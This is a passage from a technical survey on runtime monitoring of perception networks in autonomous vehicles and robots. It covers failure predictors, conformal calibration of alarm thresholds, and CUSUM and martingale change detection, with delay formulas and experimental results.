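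The classifier learned some failures specific to this network. It flagged daytime views with misleading runway markings. It also flagged one view by day but accepted it at night, when centre-line lights helped the network find its position.

In one test condition, slowing the aircraft at each alarm reduced the unsafe share of starting states from 25.75% to 18.24%. The improved classifier of Chakraborty and colleagues reduced it to 14.83%. They also tested another fallback that keeps the aircraft moving but steers it by satellite positioning whenever the classifier raises an alarm.

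These experiments label images by danger rather than by contract violation. The 2022 analysis also computed the unsafe states for an aircraft that always knew its exact position, and some states, mainly those close to the edge, were still unsafe. Designers who want alarms only for perception errors have to label the images by error instead.

### A failure that nobody recorded

A predictor learns from examples, so its most obvious weakness is a new type of failure, as with the yellow runway lines that were missing from the taxiing classifier's training data. Large datasets help less than their size suggests, because they may contain few examples of a rare failure. If a failure occurs in one frame in 100,000, a dataset of 120,000 frames, the size of the wheeled robot's, would contain about one example on average. Even if the frames were independent, there would be a 30% chance that it contained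 none.

A predictor can still work in new surroundings. Rabiee and Biswas (2023) tested one on a neural network for stereo depth, counting errors above 1 m as failures. In a simulated neighbourhood that neither model had seen, the predictor's recall fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. A method that flagged almost nothing scored 0.50 on the same scale. However, the simulator and cameras were the same, and many causes of depth error probably were too.

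Daftry and colleagues noticed that their drone's predictor raised alarms over open ground, which it had not seen in training. They had no reference measurements during those flights, so they could not check whether the depth maps were wrong.

Zimmermann and colleagues give a reason to expect the system to reject unfamiliar images. If neither model makes sense of an image, the two outputs should resemble random vectors of 64 numbers, which are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the score should be close to zero. But trained models do not produce random outputs for strange images. YOLOv8 still missed about 70% of the people in the sketches that the predictor accepted.

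A robot that labels its own data can add new failures to the training set after deployment. But it has to experience each failure first, with a working reference sensor on board, and a serious failure may destroy the robot.

### A blind spot that both models share

The predictor often uses the same camera as the perception network. Daftry and colleagues argued that it can still predict failures, because recognising that an image is difficult can be easier than interpreting it. A predictor can detect fog or glare without identifying what is behind it. This argument does not cover a pedestrian in dark clothes who blends into an otherwise clear night scene. If the image looks no different from one of an empty street, no predictor that uses only the image can tell the two scenes apart.

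Networks trained in similar ways can make similar mistakes. Gupta and colleagues trained five versions of the taxiing network from different starting points and used disagreement between them as an alarm. In some states, all five confidently gave wrong estimates, so the alarm did not go off. In others, they disagreed although the aircraft was safe. A predictor trained on failure labels has an advantage in the first case, because the labels can mark an image as bad even when every version of the network agrees on it.

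The labels can have blind spots of their own:

- The Kinect on the wheeled robot did not work in strong sunlight, so the robot could not collect labels in conditions that often cause glare.
- Bad exposure can affect the drone's camera and the stereo camera that checks it. If both depth maps contain the same error, the label records a success.
- If a detector misses a pedestrian in both images of a stereo pair, comparing the images reveals nothing.
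- For visual localisation, Rabiee and Biswas discarded every frame in which the estimated position disagreed too much with a lidar reference. They did this because the error labels depend on a good position estimate, but it removed the frames with the worst tracking from the training data.

The first three are common-cause failures that occur during data collection. They are harder to notice than common-cause failures during operation, because the predictor scores well on test data that has the same faulty labels. Simulation avoids this problem because the true state is always known, but it can only include failures that the simulator reproduces.

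### A perception network that has changed

When engineers retrain the perception network, its errors change, and Rabiee and Biswas state that the predictor then needs retraining too. They expect small updates to the network to leave most errors unchanged, so that brief further training of the predictor would be enough.

Chakraborty and colleagues retrained the taxiing network on images that had led the aircraft off the runway. The set of unsafe states shrank by 20%, but on one runway the new network failed from some states that the old one had handled safely. A predictor trained on the old network's failures would raise false alarms in the states that had become safe and could miss the new failures, even if the network's average accuracy had improved.

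Predictors that use a perception system's internal values as input are probably the most vulnerable when the system is retrained, because retraining can change what those values represent. The predictor for YOLOv8 would then receive unfamiliar inputs even if the image and the detector's output were unchanged.

If engineers have kept the raw images and reference measurements, they can run the new network on them and calculate new labels without another drive. Labels that depend on where the vehicle ends up are harder to update, because the new network would have steered it along a different path. Updating these labels for the taxiing aircraft means repeating the reachability analysis.

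Retraining the perception network also uses up recorded failures that could train the predictor. Once the network has learned from an image, its error on that image will usually be smaller than on a similar new one, so the image is a poor guide to future failures. Engineers therefore need to keep some recordings out of the network's training data. Zimmermann and colleagues instead took the predictor's labels from images that YOLOv8 had already trained on. The predictor still worked well on separate test images, but labels from unseen images might have made it better.

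### Choosing between a predictor and an OOD score

For familiar inputs, the evidence favours predictors over OOD scores, which miss most errors on such inputs. In driving tests by Advani and colleagues, a monitor trained on recorded failures far outperformed OOD scores on a planning network. The results of Zimmermann and colleagues also favour predictors.

A predictor needs labelled failures and has to be updated when the network changes. An OOD score needs only the training images, although a score based on internal features also has to be recalculated after a network update. When an input is unlike any in the recordings, a predictor can output a low probability of failure because the input doesn't resemble a known failure. An OOD score is designed to detect such inputs, even if it often fails to.

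A designer can run both the failure predictor and an OOD detector, and raise an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. The OOD score should then measure distance from the recordings that trained the predictor, since those determine where its predictions can be trusted. Rabiee and Biswas used a related check on the wheeled robot. They ran the predictor 20 times on each patch, randomly switching off some of its internal units each time, and treated large variation in the outputs as uncertainty. Discarding the least certain 30% of predictions raised the accuracy on the rest to more than 96%. A vehicle cannot discard those moments, though, and it will stop far more often if it treats each one as an alarm.

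## Setting the alarm threshold

Failure predictors and OOD detectors output scores, and the monitor needs a threshold to turn a score into an alarm. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that calibrate a model's output against past cases, can set the threshold so that the miss rate has a proven upper limit, even if the quality of the score is unknown.

### A threshold from recorded violations

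Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, developed the method for systems that warn of danger, and Sinha and colleagues adapted it to perception errors:

1. Record runs with a reference measurement of the true state, and calculate the error e at every time step.
2. From each run that contains a violation, keep the score at the first time step where e is outside the error bound. These scores form a set A, and |A| is how many there are.
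3. Choose a risk δ. In operation, raise an alarm unless the new score is lower than nearly all the scores in A.

If N of the recorded scores are higher than the new one, the monitor calculates

q = (N + 1)/(|A| + 1)

and raises an alarm when q ≤ 1 − δ. (A random number settles ties.) With 39 recorded violations and δ = 0.05, it raises an alarm whenever N is 37 or less, so the threshold is the second-lowest recorded score.

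If a new violation comes from the same conditions as the 39 recorded ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 40. The monitor misses the violation only if its score is one of the two lowest, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%, whatever the score measures.

Sinha and colleagues prove the general limit

P(miss) ≤ δ + 1/(|A| + 1) + TV(P, P′)

P is the distribution of the states, estimates and scores at the first violation in the recordings, and P′ is their distribution in operation. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P′ give to the same event. If operation exactly matches the recordings, TV is zero and the limit for 39 violations is 0.05 + 1/40 = 0.075, or 7.5%. Counting ranks gives 2/40, or 5%, so the formula's limit is somewhat higher than necessary in this case. A designer can get 5% from the formula by setting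 δ to 0.025, which makes the lowest recorded score the threshold.

Luo and colleagues tested how a bad score affects an alarm meant to warn of robot grasps that would fail. When the score was a trained network's predicted chance of success, a 5% limit on misses gave a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 11%. When they replaced the score with random numbers, misses stayed within the limit, but the alarm went off for 90% to 95% of the good grasps.

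### Why each run contributes one score

If rain spoils 200 consecutive frames, their scores are nearly identical, and treating them as independent would make the calibration look far more reliable than it is.

Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem because their safety proof needs only one alarm, no later than the first violation. Each run therefore contributes at most one score, and the scores are independent if the runs are. In operation the monitor still checks every frame. These extra checks can't add misses, because an alarm before the violation counts as a success, but they give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

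*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) also takes one score per run, but from the frame that is hardest to detect. The resulting threshold catches every relevant frame of a new run with the chosen probability. This stricter requirement would suit a vehicle that brakes only while the alarm lasts.

The limit holds on average over all the sets of recordings that engineers might have collected, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes for its own monitor. If many teams each recorded 39 violations and set δ to 0.05, their monitors would miss 5% of violations on average, but about one monitor in eleven would miss more than 10%. A team that wants 95% confidence that its own monitor misses at most 5% of violations can record 59 violations and use the lowest score as the threshold. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds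 for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm by Tong and colleagues that chooses thresholds this way.

Misses can also cluster, since one fog bank may cause the monitors in many cars to miss violations at the same time. Luo and colleagues therefore note that the guarantee is less useful to the operator of a large fleet than to a single driver, though they found little sign of clustering in their driving data.

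### The taxiing experiment

Sinha and colleagues recorded 100 calibration runs of the taxiing aircraft. The simulator supplied the true position, and a supervisor program braked the aircraft at the first violation. On average, two-thirds of the runs had clear weather throughout. In the others, one of seven disturbances, such as darkness, rain, snow or motion blur, began after 13 to 19 seconds and built up over 5 seconds. The calibration therefore probably used about 30 violations. The score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

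They then tested the monitor on 900 new runs with the same mix of weather. The miss rate stayed below the formula's limit, δ + 1/(|A| + 1), at every setting of δ. Even when that limit was only 5%, almost no runs had a false alarm.

In a test with a total limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and over 80% of the stopped runs would otherwise have failed. Most of the unnecessary stops were probably not false alarms, since a violation doesn't always take the aircraft off the runway. The planner also helped keep the aircraft on the runway by making sure at every step that it could still stop safely.

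The limit on misses applies to runs that contain a violation. If a third of all runs contain one, missing 7.5% of the violations leaves 2.5% of all runs unprotected. The paper's end-to-end guarantee does not include this factor, so it is conservative.

Calibration took far less data than training the perception network. But the test weather came from the same mix as the calibration weather, so the experiment shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) reports a similar result for a monitor that warns test pilots. A warning counted as missed unless it came a set number of seconds before the aircraft exceeded its safety limit, and the measured miss rate was again below the chosen rate.

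### Collecting enough violations

The formula cannot give a limit below 1/(|A| + 1), so a strict limit needs many recorded violations.

| Limit on misses | Fewest recorded violations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 5% | 20 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 |

With too few recorded violations, the procedure can meet the limit on missed violations only by always raising an alarm. Luo and colleagues proved that other methods based on ranking the scores can't do much better. For example, with nine violations and a 5% limit, any such method raises an alarm in at least half of all situations without a violation. They recommend about 30 violations for a 5% limit, to leave some margin.

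Engineers can collect violations faster by deliberately driving in bad weather. This doesn't invalidate the calibration, because the threshold depends only on the violations and not on how often they occur. But the violations they provoke have to resemble those that will occur in service.

Many recent robot monitors avoid the problem by calibrating only on successful runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), for example, takes the highest score from each successful run and sets the threshold so that only a chosen fraction α of such runs would exceed it. This limits the false alarm rate to α but doesn't limit missed failures, so even a monitor whose score never changed would meet the requirement. *SAFE* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) vary the threshold over the course of a run and provide the same kind of guarantee.

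*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a procedure that tests each candidate threshold against limits on false alarms and on failures not caught early. If no threshold meets both limits, the procedure returns none. A safety engineer can then conclude that the score is too weak or that there are too few recordings.

### When operation differs from the recordings

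The total variation term is the weak point of the guarantee. Suppose that one in ten violations in service comes from a sandstorm, and the recordings contain no sandstorms. The total variation distance is then at least 0.1, and if everything else matches, the limit rises from 7.5% to 17.5%. Engineers can't calculate this distance in advance because they don't know what the recordings are missing. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that no one can bound the term tightly without further assumptions.

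Like the weather, the choice of controller affects which errors occur, because different controllers take the aircraft to different places. Sinha and colleagues therefore collected their recordings with the controller they later tested. Wear and sensor drift can also change the scores over time.

Even without any such change, the limit applies to the miss rate across all violations, not to each kind separately. If snow causes 10% of violations, a monitor that misses half of those and catches all the others still has an overall miss rate of 5%.

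Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much it helps to know the threat in advance. They tested 24 monitors for image classifiers against nine threats, including new classes, blur and adversarial attacks. For each threat, they chose the threshold in four ways, using ordinary images alone or ordinary images plus examples of that threat, of the other eight, or of all nine.

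Tuning on ordinary images plus examples of the threat itself gave the best thresholds. Adding the other eight threats made the results worse. When no examples of the threat were available, ordinary images alone did at least as well as ordinary images plus the other threats, provided that the tuning used a suitable measure. Tuning on many other threats is therefore a poor substitute for knowing which ones the vehicle will meet.

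Dang and colleagues first chose thresholds using the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 experiments, this led to a threshold that rejected every image. If 80% of the tuning images are errors, rejecting everything gives a high F1 score of 0.89. The geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct images accepted avoids this problem because it is zero when every image is rejected.

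Conformal calibration has a similar weakness. If engineers have 39 rain violations and add 39 fog violations that all have higher scores, the threshold at δ = 0.05 moves from the second-lowest score to the fourth-lowest. All four of the lowest scores come from rain, so the expected miss rate in rain doubles from 5% to 10%. Calibrating each kind of weather separately avoids this, but requires enough violations from each kind and a reliable way to tell which kind is present. Using the lowest of the separate thresholds in all weather would remove the need to identify the weather, but would cause more false alarms.

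Other methods are designed to allow for change. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares robust conformal prediction, which assumes the change stays within a stated statistical distance, with adaptive conformal prediction, which keeps adjusting during operation. The adaptive method can handle any change, but its guarantee is slightly weaker.

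Adjusting the threshold in operation is risky when the vehicle has no record of its true errors, because the monitor can then only keep the alarm rate constant. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that such a monitor can hold its false-alarm rate exactly on target while missing a fault that looks like harmless drift. For instance, if a camera lens slowly gathers dirt, the threshold may rise along with the score.

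### Knowing the true state during calibration

On a real runway, engineers would need a reference such as precise satellite positioning, though only while they calibrate.

Errors in the reference can make the threshold unsafe. If the measured error passes 1.3 m later than the true error does, the engineers store the score from a later frame. By then the rain may be heavier and the score higher, which raises the threshold and causes misses. When the reference is accurate to within 0.1 m, they can guard against this by treating any measured error above 1.2 m as a violation. Some stored scores will then come from frames just before the true violation, which makes the monitor more cautious.

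### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A safety proof usually depends on assumptions besides the perception contract, which may include that the vehicle started in a suitable state and that its steering responds as modelled. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues give each assumption a monitor that outputs the estimated probability that the assumption holds, instead of an alarm. They calibrate each monitor on recorded data, so that an assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where its monitor outputs 0.8.

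If the proof needs two assumptions to hold, the simplest way to combine their confidences is to multiply them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. A weighted average is less safe because a high value can hide a low one. With equal weights, confidences of 0.95 and 0.05 average 0.5, but their product is below 0.05.

The product is exact only if the assumptions are independent. When both must hold, a shared cause of failure makes the product too low, since the true probability in the first example could be as high as 0.8. With redundant sensors, where the proof needs only one to work, a shared cause of failure makes the estimate too high. Assuming independence gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, but the true probability could be as low as 0.9.

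Ruchkin and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car climbing a hill and a simulated underwater vehicle, with a fin that sometimes jammed, following a pipeline. On each vehicle, one monitor checked the vehicle's state and another checked whether its recent behaviour fitted the model. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the car would reach the top in time and whether the underwater vehicle would stay safe.

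| Monitor | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Model only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The Bayesian combination needs recordings in which both monitors ran together, whereas the product lets separate teams build and calibrate their monitors independently.

The probabilities were less reliable than the rankings. In its worst range of confidence, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points on both systems. Recalibrating with a heavier penalty for overconfidence fixed this for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed the figure for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidences as an early warning, not as the final decision on safety.

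Later work also combined alarms directly. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) found that alarms from either of two predictors caught every failure but were often false. Requiring both predictors to raise an alarm caught 91% of failures with far fewer false alarms. Requiring agreement also weakens a conformal guarantee, because if each monitor misses up to 5% of violations, the pair can miss up to 10%.

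Few runtime monitors quantify the confidence in their results. According to *CUBICS* (2026), they typically report only whether a constraint holds, which makes their evidence hard to use in a safety argument for the whole system.

### How often an alarm is right

A limit on misses does not tell an operator how seriously to take an alarm. That depends on how common violations are. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of violations and raises an alarm in 1% of clean minutes, and that violations occur in one minute in 10,000. In 10,000 minutes of driving, about a week of continuous operation:

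- One minute contains a violation, and the monitor catches it with probability 0.95.
- The other 9,999 minutes are clean, and the monitor raises about 100 false alarms.

About 1% of the alarms are correct (0.95/(0.95 + 99.99)). Catching every violation would barely change this, because nearly all the alarms come from clean minutes. If a third of all minutes contained a violation, as a third of the taxiing runs contained bad weather, about 98% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

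Tests with many violations are therefore weak evidence of how a monitor will perform in ordinary service. The taxiing test had about 600 clear runs. Even if none had produced a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one run in 200, at 95% confidence.

The monitor in the example would interrupt the vehicle about once every 100 minutes. Passengers may tolerate that if the vehicle only slows down slightly, but stopping on a motorway this often would be dangerous. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about one of every 10,500 clean minutes. A designer can get closer to that rate by having the monitor wait for evidence from several frames before raising the alarm, but this leaves less time to react.

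## Detection delay and false alarms over time

Statisticians have studied the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay since the 1950s, at first to catch faults in factory production. Their results include a formula for the delay.

### A change at an unknown time

The theory treats the monitor's scores as a sequence X₁, X₂, and so on, one per frame. Before some unknown frame ν the scores follow a distribution f₀, and from ν onwards they follow another, f₁. For a perception contract, ν is the frame in which a violation starts. The monitor raises its alarm at frame T, and two averages describe its performance:

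- The average detection delay is the expected value of T − ν when a violation starts at ν.
- The mean time between false alarms, γ, is the expected value of T when no violation ever starts.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, note that the waiting time for a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed. A monitor that averages one hour to a false alarm therefore has about a 15% chance of raising one in any ten-minute drive.

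The delay also depends on the scores before the violation. If they happened to be unusually low, the monitor has no evidence in hand when the fog arrives. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden proposed judging a monitor by its worst case. For every possible ν and every possible history of earlier scores, one calculates the expected delay

E[(T − ν)⁺ | X₁, …, X_{ν−1}]

where ⁺ means that negative values count as zero, and takes the largest result. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace much of Lorden's early work on the problem to collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The criterion suits a safety argument, since the designer has no control over when the fog arrives.

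### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when a single score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a violation raises their mean by 1. At 10 frames a second, one false alarm an hour is one in 36,000 frames, which requires a threshold about 4 standard deviations above the violation-free mean. During a violation, each frame has a 0.12% probability of exceeding this threshold, so the monitor takes about 82 seconds on average to raise an alarm.

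Each of those frames contained some evidence, which the monitor discarded. The CUSUM procedure (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page introduced in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), keeps it. The evidence in one score is its log-likelihood ratio

ℓ(X) = log(f₁(X)/f₀(X))

which is positive when the score is more probable during a violation than without one. The monitor adds these up, but never lets the total fall below zero:

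W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ(X_n)), with W₀ = 0

The detector raises an alarm when W_n reaches a threshold b. In the example, ℓ(X) = X − 0.5, so scores of 0.2, −0.4, 1.8, 0.9 and 1.4 give W_n values of 0, 0, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.6. Without the floor at zero, W_n would become very negative during an hour of good driving, and a violation would have to offset that total before it could trigger an alarm.

Lorden proved a lower limit on the worst-case delay for a given false-alarm rate, and CUSUM approaches this limit as false alarms become rare. According to *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026), Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM attains the optimum. However, as Xie and colleagues explain, the single-frame threshold gives the highest probability of an alarm in the frame where the change occurs. Sinha and colleagues need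 this for the taxiing aircraft because they allow no delay. With a shift of one standard deviation, though, that probability is 0.12%, so requiring immediate detection is realistic only when a violation makes the score jump.

### The delay formula

The average of ℓ(X) during a violation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) dx

The divergence measures how much evidence one frame provides on average. It is zero if violations do not affect the score, and it is larger the more the two distributions differ.

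During a violation, W rises by D per frame on average, so it takes about b/D frames to reach the threshold. Setting b to log γ keeps the mean time between false alarms at γ frames or more. Together these give

average delay ≈ log γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

where the logarithm is natural and both times are in frames. For normally distributed scores whose mean shifts by μ standard deviations, D is μ²/2. With one false alarm an hour at 10 frames a second, log 36,000 is 10.5. A shift of one standard deviation gives a D of 0.5 and a delay of 21 frames, or 2.1 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 42 m. A shift of two standard deviations gives a D of 2 and a delay of about half a second, or 10 m.

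| Mean time between false alarms | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5.1 s | 1.3 s | 0.3 s |
| 1 hour | 8.4 s | 2.1 s | 0.5 s |
| 1,000 hours | 13.9 s | 3.5 s | 0.9 s |

Reducing false alarms from one a minute to one in 1,000 hours, a factor of 60,000, lengthens the detection delay by a factor of only 2.7. Halving the shift lengthens the delay by a factor of 4. A designer who needs a faster alarm therefore gains more from a better score than from tolerating more false alarms.

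By the formula, even weak scores can be useful when combined over many frames. The best OOD score in Advani and colleagues' lane tests had an AUROC of 0.73 and would reject most good frames if used frame by frame. For normal distributions, that AUROC corresponds to a shift of 0.87 standard deviations. CUSUM could then detect a lasting violation in 2.8 seconds with one false alarm an hour, but only if every frame provided independent evidence, which video frames do not.

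The formula applies in the limit of very rare false alarms, and it slightly overestimates the delay here. With the threshold tuned to exactly one false alarm an hour, the average delay for a shift of one standard deviation is closer to 18 frames than the formula's 21. The variation around this average is a larger concern. In this example, about one delay in twenty is nearly twice as long as the average, and a safety argument has to allow for those delays too.

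D also measures the change in the score, which may be only weakly related to the size of the perception error. When a network misidentifies painted markings as the centre line with high confidence, an OOD score may not change. If it doesn't, D is zero and the monitor will raise an alarm only by chance.

### Consecutive frames are correlated

A shadow that raises the score in one frame will probably raise it in the next ten, and CUSUM counts it each time. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further frame, a CUSUM monitor designed for one false alarm an hour will raise at least one a minute.

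The designer can correct for this by comparing each score with what the previous scores would predict, and adding up only the new evidence. Xie and colleagues describe a general theory for this case, in which an information rate I replaces D in the delay formula. For scores whose correlation ρ fades in this way,

I = D × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, I is a third of D, so the delay for a shift of one standard deviation rises from 2.1 to 6.3 seconds. With ρ = 0.9, the delay is 19 times as long as for independent frames. A faster camera does little to shorten the delay, because frames taken closer together are more correlated.

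### The violation may be unfamiliar or gradual

To calculate ℓ, the monitor needs f₁, the distribution of scores during a violation. The optimality proofs assume that f₁ is known, but engineers have few recordings of violations to estimate it from.

Suppose a designer builds CUSUM for a shift of one standard deviation and keeps the threshold at 10.5. If the true shift is two standard deviations, detection is only slightly slower, taking 7 frames instead of the 5 needed by a version built for that shift. If the true shift is half a standard deviation, the average increment during a violation is zero, and the alarm takes about 14 seconds. At a quarter of a standard deviation, W tends to fall even during the violation, and the average delay exceeds four minutes. Building CUSUM for the smallest shift that matters avoids these long delays but slows the response to large shifts. For example, a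 version built for half a standard deviation takes 12 frames to detect a shift of two.

Xie and colleagues describe two ways to avoid choosing a shift in advance. The generalised likelihood ratio method tries every possible shift at each frame and keeps the one that fits best, while the mixture method averages over them. Neither has a simple recursion in general, so the monitor has to store past scores, usually only those in a limited window.

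Fog and dirt also build up gradually, whereas the theory assumes a sudden change. If the mean score takes 10 seconds to rise by one standard deviation, a CUSUM designed for that shift will raise an alarm after roughly 9 seconds. If the error leaves its bound at 10 seconds, this alarm is about 1 second early. If the error grows faster than the score and leaves its bound at 3 seconds, the alarm is about 6 seconds late. A delay measured from the start of the buildup therefore differs from one measured from the violation.

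### Conformal martingales

A conformal martingale needs only recordings of normal operation. It converts each new score into a p-value, the fraction of the recorded scores that are at least as high, and then in effect bets that p-values will be low. Starting with a stake of 1, it multiplies the stake at each frame by

ε p^(ε − 1)

for some ε between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. As long as new frames resemble the recorded ones and the p-values are independent, the factor averages exactly 1. A process like this, whose expected next value is its present value, is called a martingale. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so an alarm at 100 is strong evidence of a change. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row are enough to get there from 1.

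But the stake usually shrinks in normal operation, because most p-values reduce it. After ten minutes of normal operation at 10 frames a second, it is so small that it would take over a minute to reach 100, even if every p-value from then on were 0.01.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, solved this by having the monitor discard old evidence. One version calculates the martingale over only the last 5 to 20 frames. The other generates several variations of each image, calculates a martingale from them, and feeds its logarithm into CUSUM. Discarding old evidence gives up the 1% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. They also acknowledged that p-values from consecutive frames are not guaranteed to be independent.

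They tested both versions on a simulated car that approached a stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h and estimated the distance by camera. The network's training data covered rain settings up to 20 out of 100. In 92 runs the rain gradually rose past 20, and the monitors detected it every time, with an average delay of 12 to 21 frames. At 20 frames a second, that is 0.6 to 1 second, in which a car moving at 25 m/s travels 15 to 26 m. They counted the delay from the moment the rain setting passed 20, not from a violation of an error bound. Each simulation stopped at the alarm, so the test did not show whether braking then would have prevented a crash.

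In the 108 runs without heavy rain, there were at most two false alarms, and with several settings there were none. One of these runs lasted 7 seconds. If the others were about as long, all 108 add up to less than 13 minutes of driving. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as 14 an hour.

In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) compared a conformal martingale with CUSUM on an off-road robot. The robot's camera network estimated the risk that continuing would soon become unsafe, and people had marked 142 moments in the recordings when this was the case. Both rules used the same risk score, and each rule's threshold was set for ten false alarms an hour.

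| Rule | Hazards detected, out of 142 |
|---|---|
| CUSUM | 85 |
| Single-frame threshold | 53 |
| Conformal martingale | 16 |

Hazards raised the score weakly for several seconds, the pattern CUSUM is designed to detect. CUSUM's median delay was 3.72 seconds, and its actual false-alarm rate ranged from 7.3 to 12.9 an hour across the five test sites. The thresholds came from only two minutes of normal driving per site, whereas a robot with ten false alarms an hour averages one every six minutes. The test used dangerous terrain, such as steep banks, rather than perception errors, so it provides evidence about the rules for accumulating scores.

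### Detecting a shift across many runs

Another way to avoid correlated frames is to use only one frame from each run. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) gave a small network one old and one new image and had it guess which was newer. If conditions have not changed, no network can be right more than half the time on average. Each correct guess multiplies a martingale by 1.46 and each wrong guess by 0.54, and the alarm sounds when the martingale reaches 100. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%.

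The method was tested on a simulated taxiing aircraft as afternoon turned to evening. It raised the alarm after 14.45 runs on average, compared with 161 for a conformal martingale, which also missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. The method's own martingale needs at least 13 correct guesses in a row to reach 100, so the average delay was close to the shortest possible. In a laboratory test, a floating robot docked repeatedly with a target that gained a white strip after each run. The alarm came at run 21, and the robot first failed to dock at run 30.

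Luo and colleagues' method needs at least 13 runs, so it cannot stop an aircraft that is leaving the runway, and they state that they did not design it to trigger interventions within a run. It suits slow changes such as an ageing camera, or a fleet in which many vehicles each contribute an image on the same day. The operator can then retrain the network or take the vehicles out of service before the runtime monitor has to act.

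### Modelling how driving errors switch

Errors can also vary widely in normal operation. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, studied software that predicts where other road users will go. Its errors alternated between a low mode in simple traffic and a high mode in complicated traffic. A monitor that treats all normal errors as coming from one fixed distribution may raise a false alarm at a busy junction.

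Guo and Su described the switching with a hidden Markov model. At each step the system is in one of two modes, which the monitor cannot observe directly. The chance of switching depends only on the current mode, and each mode has its own distribution of errors. They fitted the model to three public datasets of real traffic:

- NGSIM, from American motorways, where the chance of switching was 0.15 to 0.32 per step
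- nuScenes, from mixed city traffic in Boston and Singapore
- ApolloScape, from dense traffic in Beijing, where the chance reached 0.91 in areas with many pedestrians

Their monitor uses pairs of consecutive errors, which reflect the switching as well as the size of the errors. It groups the pairs into blocks of 50 steps, measures how far each block's distribution is from the training distribution, and accumulates the differences as CUSUM does. It requires no advance information about the errors after the change. Guo and Su proved an upper limit on the delay that grows in proportion to the threshold, while the mean time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold. The limit on the delay therefore again grows with the logarithm of the mean time between false alarms.

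Shifting the recorded paths of vehicles by about half a metre on average created changes at known moments and more than doubled the prediction errors. With normally distributed errors, the detection delay was 17.5 steps, compared with 26.9 for the next best method. With a distribution that produces more extreme values, the delays were 20.7 and 34.4 steps. When the distribution after the change was unknown, the delay was 16.7 steps, about the same as the 16.4 steps of a CUSUM designed for a minimum shift.

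These delays are hard to convert into metres on a road. The paper gives the mean time between false alarms as "2" without a unit. If this is a base-10 logarithm, as in the earlier *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025), false alarms came every 100 steps on average, or every 10 seconds at ten steps a second. The algorithm as written can raise an alarm only at the end of a 50-step block, which does not fit a worst-case delay of 17.5 steps, although the paper mentions sliding-window updates that might explain the mismatch.

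The 2025 method, a CUSUM with separate thresholds for the two modes, had delays of 11 to 13 steps with a false alarm every 2,200 to 3,000 steps, or every four to five minutes at ten steps a second. By the logarithmic formula, reducing false alarms to one an hour would lengthen the delay by about a third. In the same paper, the delay was longer when the monitor had less information about f₁, the distribution after the change. It was 8.2 steps with the full distribution, 9.1 with only the mean and variance, and 12.4 with neither.

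Both methods require the car to measure its prediction errors. It can measure the full error of a three-second forecast only three seconds later, which adds to the delay. It also relies on its own perception to observe where the other vehicles went, so the measured errors may be wrong if perception has failed. A monitor for a perception contract would have to apply the same mathematics to indirect evidence, such as the disagreement between two sensors.

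### The time budget

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it. Counting from the start of the violation,

t_detection + t_decision + t_actuation + t_manoeuvre ≤ t_hazard

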